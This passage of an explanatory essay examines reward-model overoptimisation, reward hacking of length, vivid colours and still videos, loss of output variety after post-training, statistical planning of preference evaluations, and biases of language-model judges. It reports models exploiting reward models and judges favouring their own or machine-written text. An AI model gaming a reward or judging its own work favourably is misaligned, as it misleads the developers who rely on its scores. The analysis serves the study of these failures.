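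## What strong optimisation does to taste

Preference training can also give a model new faults. A reward model may be right on average across ordinary outputs, but training pushes the model towards the outputs with the highest scores, which include some that the reward model overrates as well as some that are good.

Suppose three stories each deserve a 5, and the reward model gives them 4, 5 and 6. Its average error is zero, but a developer who keeps the top-scoring story will expect a 6 and get a 5.

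### Choosing the best of n outputs

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n outputs and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose that the score is quality plus an independent error, that both follow bell curves, and that quality has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 point. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much of the winner's score is real:

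true gain = predicted gain × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

The table applies it to the best of 16 outputs. The highest of 16 draws from a bell curve averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean.

| Standard deviation of the error | Predicted gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 0.5 | 1.97 | 1.58 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 3.95 | 0.79 |

As the reward model's error grows, the predicted gain rises and the true gain falls. A developer who looked only at the scores would conclude that optimising against the least accurate reward model had produced the best stories.

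Under these assumptions, optimising harder still helps. With an error of 1 point, choosing from 1,000 outputs instead of 16 raises the true gain from 1.25 to 2.29, although the predicted gain rises to 4.58. Gao and colleagues point out that errors of this kind cannot make the true gain fall. It can fall only if the reward model is badly wrong about some unusual outputs.

Suppose instead that the reward model scores 999 outputs in 1,000 exactly right. The other is a story of average quality, full of lavish adjectives, which the model scores 10 points too high. The mean error is only 0.01 points, and about one in 500 random test pairs would include such a story.

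| Outputs to choose from | Chance of including an overrated story | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2% | 1.74 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 0.00 |

### How far to optimise

Gao and colleagues looked for this rise and fall in real reward models. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The gold score rose at first and later fell. For best-of-n sampling, it followed this curve:

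gold gain = d × (a − b × d)

Here a and b are constants, and d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the outputs have moved from the starting model's. The gain peaks when d is a/(2b) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning produced a similar curve, with the logarithm of d in place of d inside the brackets.

A penalty for drifting from the starting model did not improve the gold score at any given distance. It had a similar effect to stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. They also calculated that, under simplifying assumptions, k rounds of collecting fresh labels and retraining the reward model during training add b × d × log k to the gold gain, so four rounds add twice as much as two. Fresh labels reduce the damage from unusual outputs but not the ordinary shortfall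 in the first table.

DPO has the same problem, although it trains no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve describing overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits the win rates of DPO-style models, as judged by GPT-4.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a developer should optimise with a given number of labels. For a simplified model of training, they proved this limit:

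true gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of quality, and p is the share of possible outputs that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further drift cannot raise the limit and may lead the model towards overrated outputs. Collecting more comparisons raises the limit set by the data very slowly. If p is 1, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 24%.

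The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score grew roughly as the theory predicts, even when random noise reversed 33.6% of the labels. For the smallest reward model, a logarithm fits about as well as the square root of a logarithm, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. The experiments provide little evidence about judges who share a bias, because the label reversals were random.

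### Long answers, vivid colours and still videos

Length is the best-known target of over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues saw optimised models write very long answers even when people would prefer short ones. A reward model can learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, then apply that rule to lengths at which it no longer holds. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that correcting for length during training did not reduce over-optimisation and might have made it worse.

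Light, colour and detail are among the features of images that are easy to optimise. Shen and colleagues used HPSv2, which favours bright and vivid images, to train an inpainting model that already produced vivid ones. The results were too bright, too intricate and unnaturally colourful. As the researchers added training data, the scores from HPSv2 and three other reward models improved, while GPT-4's scores eventually fell. Agreement among several reward models is therefore weak evidence of progress if they share a bias.

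Their combined ranking from nine reward models resisted this decline. For each generator, the best single reward model did slightly better than the combined ranking by GPT-4's scores on their main benchmark. But the best model was different for each generator, and with the combined ranking the researchers didn't have to guess which to use.

Portraits offer another target, glossy skin, which Xu and colleagues' instruction to look for artificial smoothing may help to guard against.

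Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *SoliReward*, tried to remove score differences that a generator could exploit from a video reward model. Annotators marked each video as a pass or a fail on qualities such as whether bodies looked deformed. The usual Bradley-Terry loss pushes the scores of passes above those of fails but doesn't limit how much scores differ among passes. One passing video might score 6 and another 3 only because the first has some irrelevant feature, and a generator trained on these scores would then learn to produce that feature.

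The researchers therefore added pairs of passing videos and treated each pair as a tie:

tie loss = −½ log P(A preferred) − ½ log P(B preferred)

The loss is 0.69 when two passing videos have equal scores and 1.55 when their scores differ by 3 points, so training pulls the scores together. The table shows what happened when Lian and colleagues trained a video generator with each reward model. Both measures of video quality are automated.

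| Reward model | Accuracy | Human fidelity | Motion quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | | 0.843 | −0.098 |
| Usual loss | 77.6% | 0.869 | 0.172 |
| With ties | 78.3% | 0.900 | 0.330 |

The reward models were almost equally accurate on existing verdicts, but the one trained with ties improved human fidelity about twice as much. In another test, adding a loss that trained the reward model to classify each video as a pass or a fail hardly changed its accuracy, but the gap between passing and failing scores shrank by 20% and motion quality fell to 0.115. Reward models with similar accuracy on existing verdicts can therefore produce very different results in training.

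Treating all outputs that pass as equally good makes sense when checking images for deformed hands, but less sense for fiction, where readers care about the difference between a competent story and a wonderful one.

Lian and colleagues also found that five annotators agreed 77% of the time when they judged single videos and 55% when they compared two. These percentages exaggerate the advantage of single judgements. The reported kappas (0.49 and 0.35) imply that chance alone would produce 55% agreement on single videos and only about 30% on comparisons, presumably because annotators could also call a tie when comparing videos.

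Penalties for drift can have side effects. Zhai and colleagues argue that applying a penalty at every step of making a video pushes the generator towards safe outputs with little movement. They replaced the KL penalty with one based on Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another. With their recalibrated reward model, one generator's movement score rose from 35.6 to 36.5. But that comparison changed the training labels, not the penalty, so it doesn't show whether the new penalty helped.

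### The Artificial Hivemind

Optimisation can also reduce variety even when every individual output is good. A reader who asks for one metaphor loses nothing if everyone else gets the same one, so people can notice the loss of variety only by comparing many outputs.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 real requests that have many possible good answers. They gave 100 of them to more than 70 language models and took 50 answers per request from each model. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared the lists using cosine similarity, which has a maximum of 1. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. Between different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family wrote the same motto for a social media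 page, word for word.

These similarities are hard to interpret without a suitable comparison. Jiang and colleagues report a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers from the whole collection, but they describe this as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) built a stricter baseline by pairing original answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was already 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8, compared with 61% of all same-request pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. Some of the sameness is therefore real, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same question.

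Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers mentioned a river. But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and neither study measured how often people today would make the comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with human participants but suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

### Why preference training favours the typical

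Training on pooled votes can almost eliminate a minority's favourite style, as in the example of the thriller and the experimental story. Even a narrow lead for the majority's favourite can cause much of this loss. With a drift penalty β of 0.1, a lead of 0.3 points multiplies a style's odds by 20.

Reward models may also give some outputs a lead they don't deserve. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgements, 25 for each item, and found that reward models matched people's ratings less well when the outputs were of similar quality. Part of that drop is unavoidable, as it is when wine judges score very similar wines, but even a small error matters when training magnifies it.

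In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that annotators systematically favour familiar text, which they call typicality bias. They report finding this bias in preference datasets and explain it with established results in cognitive psychology. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarises evidence that annotators tend to prefer answers to which the starting model assigns higher probability, even among equally correct answers. A reward that perfectly captured annotators' preferences would still contain this bias.

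A slight bias in the reward can have a large effect. Suppose the reward is quality plus t times the logarithm of an output's starting probability, and training penalises drift from the starting model with weight β. For equally good outputs, the exact solution raises each starting probability to the power 1 + t/β and rescales the results. The table shows three equally good metaphors with t at 0.2 and β at 0.1, so the power is 3.

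| Metaphor for time | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| River | 50% | 78% |
| Thief | 30% | 17% |
| Weaver | 20% | 5% |

With this bias, annotators would choose the river over the weaver only 55% of the time, a preference that a developer could easily overlook. Yet the river goes from 2.5 times as common as the weaver to almost 16 times as common.

### Sameness before preference training

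Preference training is not the only cause. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured variety at each stage of training for versions of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers release its intermediate stages. The Think version learned from reasoning written by two other models, while the Instruct version also learned from a broader set of examples. The researchers generated 16 outputs for each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the outputs differed in meaning.

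| Stage | Think, change in variety | Instruct, change in variety |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on example answers | −62% | −38% |
| DPO on preference pairs | −4% | −23% |
| Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards | +4% | −5% |
| Variety left at the end | 38% | 34% |

The percentages are the shares of the base model's variety that each version kept. A version trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept 93%, so the example answers seem to have caused most of the loss.

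This doesn't rule out preference training as a cause. Many of the example answers came from models such as GPT-4 that had already been through preference training, and its effects may have carried over. A GPT model also judged some of Olmo's preference pairs, so human labels might have had a different effect at the DPO stage.

In creative writing, the effective number of different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6 for both versions. A language-model judge still preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The version that skipped the example answers kept almost all of its variety but won only about half of its comparisons. Some of the lost variety was probably incoherent writing that readers would not want.

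On the same writing task, the Think version's stories became more alike in meaning, even though a measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Counting different words would therefore not have shown the change.

Training can leave outputs too varied as well as too similar. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that, depending on the model and the dataset, outputs can vary more than the human texts they are meant to match.

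### Restoring variety

The obvious remedy, raising the sampling temperature so that the model chooses words more randomly, often fails. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked models to choose among options that should have been equally likely, and more than 94% of calls returned the same option. In some cases, the model's internal score for the top option was more than 14 points ahead on a logarithmic scale, or odds of over a million to one. Doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 would still leave odds of about 1,100 to one.

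Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to ask the model for several answers and the probability of each. A model that always tells the same joke when asked for one may still be able to produce many others, and asking for five prompts it to produce some of them. A program can then pick one at random, weighted by the stated probabilities. This requires no retraining, but it cannot recover ideas the model no longer produces in any form.

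Rewording the request also helps somewhat. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to act as a poet known for startling imagery, variety across all 15 models rose from 43.7 to 120.2 on one measure of how many directions the answers spread in. Among answers the researchers could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been chance, and the researchers did not test whether the new metaphors were good.

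Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use cannot solve the problem alone. They base this on the finding that switching off the Think model's reasoning did not restore variety, but that is little evidence about prompts that ask for several answers. Their case for changing the training data is stronger. The broader examples used to train the Instruct version restored some of the variety that the Think version's fine-tuning had removed, although DPO then removed much of it again.

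Lian and colleagues' ties suggest another approach. If training with a drift penalty is solved exactly, two outputs with equal rewards keep their original relative odds. So if annotators could mark stories as equally good, and the reward model learned to score them equally, training could remove bad stories without favouring one good style over another. This is a prediction, because Lian and colleagues did not measure variety. It also depends on annotators calling a tie when a strange story is as good as a familiar one.

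## Measuring success without a reliable judge

A developer who has changed a model's training, perhaps by letting annotators declare ties, still has to find out whether people prefer the new outputs. If the readers comparing old and new outputs are unreliable, the new model's win rate will understate the improvement, and the developer will need many more comparisons to detect it.

### How many comparisons a test needs

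Researchers often plan a test to have 80% power at the 5% level. If the two models are equally good, such a test will wrongly report a difference 5% of the time. If the new model's true win rate is p, the test will detect the difference 80% of the time, provided that the number of independent comparisons is at least:

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

If a new model's true win rate is 60%, detecting its lead takes about 190 comparisons. If a quarter of the verdicts flip at random, the measured win rate falls to 55%, and detecting the lead takes about 780. The flips halve the measured lead, and halving the lead roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed.

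| True win rate | Comparisons needed without flips | Apparent win rate if a quarter flip | Comparisons needed with flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 47 | 60% | 190 |
| 60% | 190 | 55% | 780 |
| 55% | 780 | 52.5% | 3,100 |

Some tests of creative work use far fewer comparisons than the formula requires. The screenwriter who preferred a trained system's script in 9 of 15 pairs gave it a 60% win rate, but 15 pairs is less than a tenth of the required number.

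Repeated verdicts from one judge are not independent. A reader who likes short sentences will favour the model that writes them in pair after pair. If two verdicts from the same judge correlate at ρ, then m verdicts from each of k judges carry as much information as this number of independent ones:

km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose 20 judges compare 39 pairs each, giving 780 verdicts, and the correlation ρ between verdicts from the same judge is only 0.05. Those verdicts provide about as much information as 270 independent ones, so the chance of detecting a 55% win rate falls from 80% to 37%. The same 20 judges can never provide the equivalent of more than 400 independent verdicts, however many pairs they compare. If each judge compares only ten pairs, the developer needs about 114 judges to restore the 80% chance of detection.

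The same problem arises when many judges compare responses to the same few prompts. Suppose the new model wins 55% of the time on average, but its win rate varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 15 points. A test with ten prompts will typically miss the average by 15/√10, or 4.7 points, which is almost as large as the model's 5-point lead over an even split. A million judges would not reduce that error, because they would only measure those ten prompts more precisely. The margin of error should therefore reflect the differences between judges and between prompts, not just the number of verdicts.

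### A sound protocol

A developer can guard against most of the problems with human judges by planning for them before the evaluation starts:

1. Recruit judges who did not supply the training labels, and use prompts that the model did not meet in training. The original annotators may share a bias that the model has learned to satisfy.
2. Run separate panels of experts and ordinary readers. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, the prompted models won 27% of the time with experts and 57% with general readers. An equal mix would give 42%, which describes neither group.
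3. Randomise the order of the two outputs for each judge, and hide which model wrote them.
4. Hide some repeated pairs among the new ones, as wine researchers do with repeated glasses, and swap the positions the second time.
5. Report how often judges agreed with one another beside the win rate.

Hidden repeats let the developer estimate how many verdicts flip. If a quarter do, judges will repeat their choice 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), and the developer can convert an apparent win rate of 55% into a true one of 60%. But the conversion needs a lot of data. With 100 repeated pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the flip rate runs from about 17% to 38%, so the true win rate could be anywhere from 58% to 70%, even before allowing for error in the 55%. A judge who sees a repeat in the same session may also make the same choice only because she remembers it, so the developer has to wait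 some weeks or use short passages.

Agreement between readers helps to interpret a win rate. Suppose the new model wins 60% of the time. If two readers of the same pair agree only 52% of the time, the result is consistent with readers slightly preferring the new model on every prompt. If they agree 84% of the time, the new model must be clearly better on some prompts and clearly worse on others, and the developer should look at the ones it lost. Agreement also limits how accurately any automatic judge can predict readers' verdicts.

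### Language models as judges

Human panels are slow and expensive, so developers often ask a language model which output is better. Lin and colleagues list speed, scale and consistency among the reasons. Consistency is easy to achieve because a model usually gives the same answer to the same question when random sampling is turned off.

A repeatable judge can still be wrong. Suppose a model always chooses the first of two stories. It will repeat each verdict if the order stays the same and reverse it if the stories swap places. *Think Before You Score* found a milder form of this bias in judgments of images. Asking for a verdict in both orders exposes the bias, but a model that always chooses the longer story would pass that test. Only a comparison with people's verdicts would reveal that bias.

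Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) made such a comparison in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, using 100 human-written stories from a Reddit writing forum and 100 stories by five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Human readers and one large open-source model rated the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities, without being told who had written them.

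| Quality | Readers, human stories | Readers, AI stories | Machine judge, human stories | Machine judge, AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |

Readers found the two sets about equally creative. The machine judge rated the AI stories higher on all 11 qualities and gave every one of them a perfect 5 for creativity. A judge that gives every AI story the same score can't be used to tell whether a new model writes more creatively than an old one. Asking it to choose between two stories might be more informative, but Tutone and colleagues tested only ratings.

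They call the result self-preference, but the stories came from five different models, so it is better described as a general preference for machine writing. They also say that the judge's scores completely failed to correlate with people's, which is too strong. On the human-written stories, the rank correlation for creativity was 0.23. Leaving ties aside, the judge and the readers ranked two stories in the same order about 62% of the time, roughly as often as two of Ashton's wine judges would agree on the order of two wines. For surprise, the correlation was 0.01, no better than chance.

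The machine judge's creativity ratings also seemed to measure something different from readers' ratings. Readers' creativity ratings were closely related to their ratings for novelty, originality and surprise, whereas the machine's were most closely related to elaboration. The machine also gave lower originality scores to stories whose wording was harder for it to predict. The AI stories scored higher, so if they were also more predictable, that may explain part of the pattern. But *Play Favorites* (2025) cites separate evidence that machine judges favour predictable text. Training against such a judge could therefore make stories more detailed and more alike.

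Simple statistics did no better. The Creativity Index measures how much of a text's wording does not appear elsewhere on the web, and its correlation with readers' ratings of creativity was only 0.07.

### Whether models prefer their own work

A model that chooses its own story may be biased, or its story may be better. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that in earlier research, a high rate of models choosing their own output could have either explanation.

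One way to separate self-preference from answer quality is to compare where a model ranks its own answer with where other models rank it. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) did this with eight models that judged answers to medical questions, and found self-preference in all of them. The model with the best answers overall had only the fourth-largest bias, so quality alone does not explain the effect. However, any bias that all eight models share would cancel out of this comparison, and that could include a general preference for machine writing.

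A judge's errors can also look like self-preference. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) controlled for this by using other models of similar ability as a baseline. On mathematics problems, measured self-preference fell by about 99% on average. On a multiple-choice exam, it remained statistically significant for 7 of 11 models. A developer can't simply apply the same control to fiction, because no answer key shows when the judge has made an error.

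Using better models as judges may not reduce self-preference bias. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models and found that the more capable ones were no less biased, and sometimes more biased.

Hiding the author's name is as important with machine judges as with people. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that labeling a text as the judge's own or another's can bias the judge's verdict in either direction.

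### Combining machine and human verdicts

Machine verdicts are cheap, so a developer can collect enough of them to make a tiny bias look like a firm result. Suppose a judge's bias toward elaborate prose gives the worse of two models 52% of the wins in 10,000 comparisons. Chance alone would produce a lead that large less than 0.01% of the time.

In a safer design, an AI judge compares every pair, people judge a random sample, and the developer uses the human verdicts to correct the AI judge's bias. The benefit depends on how often the AI judge agrees with people. Suppose people judge 400 pairs, the AI judge compares a very large number, and verdicts are split about evenly between the two models being tested. If the AI judge matches people 90% of the time, the best weighting makes the combined result as precise as about 1,100 human verdicts. At 66% agreement, the result is only as precise as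 about 445.

*Automated Grader Agreement Ceiling*, an unsigned research note, reports that an automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time on complex professional work, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Agreement was highest for weaker models, whose outputs were easier to tell from human work. Automated graders may therefore save less human effort as models improve.

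### Sales, prices and survival

A developer could measure what people buy, reread or remember instead of relying on judges. These outcomes are less artificial than a score sheet, but they measure different things, and producers can influence all of them.

| Criterion | What it measures | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | How many people decided to buy | Advertising or a misleading cover |
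| Price | What buyers will pay for quality, scarcity and reputation together | Restricting supply |
| Client acceptance | Whether work is good enough for its purpose | Accepting only easy commissions |
| Rereading | Whether people return to a work they know | Leaving out information so that readers have to go back |
| Survival | Whether later generations keep a work in use | Putting it on school syllabuses |
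| Chemical measurements | What a wine contains | Adjusting whatever the formula rewards |

Client acceptance is perhaps the most practical measure of success for commissioned work. In the Remote Labor Index, evaluators compare an AI system's work on freelance projects, including graphic design, video and audio, with a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5's work was at least as good as the professional's in 15.8% of projects, compared with 2.5% for the best system at the benchmark's release. But evaluators decide what a client would accept, so the result still depends on human judges.

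The research group Epoch AI applies a similar test to tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models, including the top two on Epoch's benchmark index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In an earlier round that included graphic design, Claude Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's style but still produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a clean, simple one (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The best models in that round met 65% of the criteria on average, yet Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. An average over many criteria can hide a single fault that would make an editor reject a story.

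Hume recommended rereading, which gives a reader time to correct a hasty first impression. But how often someone rereads a book is a poor measure of how much they enjoyed it. A student may reread a dull novel before an exam, and someone who admires a harrowing novel may never read it again.

Survival over decades comes closest to Hume's standard. In *Awards, Success and Aesthetic Quality in the Arts*, Ginsburgh (2003) compared prizes with later reputation. For films from 1950 to 1980, he measured reputation with three lists of the best films ever made, all published in the late 1990s. In 18 of the 31 years, the Oscar for best picture did not go to the film that people later considered the best. The 1952 winner, *The Greatest Show on Earth*, appears on none of the lists, while *Singin' in the Rain*, which was not nominated for best picture that year, appears on all three.

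The Academy chose the later favourite 13 times. Picking at random from the five nominees each year would have done so only about six times, even if the favourite was always nominated. But the people who compiled the lists knew which films had won, and this may have influenced them.

Booker Prize juries did worse. Ginsburgh counted the editions of each book that appeared between 11 and 20 years after its nomination. Only 3 of 14 winners had more editions than the other books on their shortlists. With about five books for every winner, choosing at random would also have produced about three such successes. Ginsburgh and Weyers (2013), in *Nominees, winners, and losers*, suggest choosing about five works and rewarding them equally. A developer could likewise report that several versions of a model are tied.

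Commercial success and lasting reputation are loosely related. In Ginsburgh's sample of prominent films, those on all three lists earned about 1.8 times as much from cinemas as those on none. Oscar winners earned about 2.6 times as much as films without a nomination, though he could not tell whether the prize raised their income or went to films that were already popular.

He came closer to an answer with the Queen Elisabeth piano competition, where pianists perform in a random order that affects their placing but not their ability. He used this order to estimate that each higher place added about 2.4 points to critics' later ratings, on a scale of 0 to 48. The estimate also relies on differences between men and women, which may affect careers in other ways. Still, it suggests that a verdict can create some of the later success that seems to confirm it. If a company promotes the stories its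 reward model scores highest, those stories will probably attract the most readers too.

A developer can't wait twenty years to evaluate a model. She could instead ask a language model to judge which books from old shortlists would last, but its training data probably included discussion of their reputations, so it could succeed without any taste.

### The dispute over machine wine criticism

Wine seems to offer a way around human judges because a laboratory can measure its composition. In *Wine-tasting*, Lewin (2026) argues that a machine could replace the wine critic. Partly in response to Hodgson's findings, he proposes an automated laboratory that would measure colour, acidity, sugar, alcohol and aromatic compounds, including some too faint for people to smell. A neural network would learn how these measurements relate to the world's published tasting notes. It could then write notes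 on new wines, predict how they will age and imitate the perspectives of different critics. Lewin expects it to be "utterly incorruptible" and more objective than any single expert.

Three Quarks Daily's *Will AI Replace Wine Criticism?* replies that measuring a wine's chemistry is different from perceiving the wine. The amount of sugar in a wine differs from how sweet it tastes, and aromatic compounds affect one another in complicated ways. Its author accepts that a machine need not smell a wine to predict what people will smell, so this objection is about how hard the prediction is and doesn't show that it is impossible.

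A deeper objection is that predicting a score differs from justifying it. A network trained on past criticism might learn that critics reward a certain combination of ripeness and oak, but that would not explain why such wines deserve praise. A good critic describes how a wine changes in the glass and helps other tasters notice it. She may also recognise a wine that fits no existing category and revise her standards for it. The network could detect that the wine is unusual without being able to assess whether the difference matters.

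The two sides also disagree about what makes critics differ. Lewin mostly treats their inconsistency as error, while the reply values each critic's informed perspective. Both are partly right. In Ashton's averages, about half the variance in a wine judge's scores is occasion noise, which a machine could remove without losing the judge's perspective. The stable differences between critics are worth keeping, and Lewin's critical personas might preserve some of them.

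Lewin's claim that the network would be objective is harder to defend. Like Goldberg's formulas, it could be more consistent than the experts it learned from while repeating any bias they share. Lewin also wants it to use reviews of a wine's earlier vintages, which would give a famous estate an advantage that blind tasting is meant to prevent. Even if nobody can bribe the network, a producer who learned which measurements raise the score could exploit it by adjusting the wine to score higher, much as a language model learns to satisfy a reward model.

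Lewin proposes such a machine but reports no results from one. A useful first test would be to have critics taste new wines blind and check whether the machine predicts their average score better than a single critic does. To test the reply's stronger claim, researchers could train the machine only on notes written before a new style became popular, then see whether it rates the first wines in that style as highly as critics later did.
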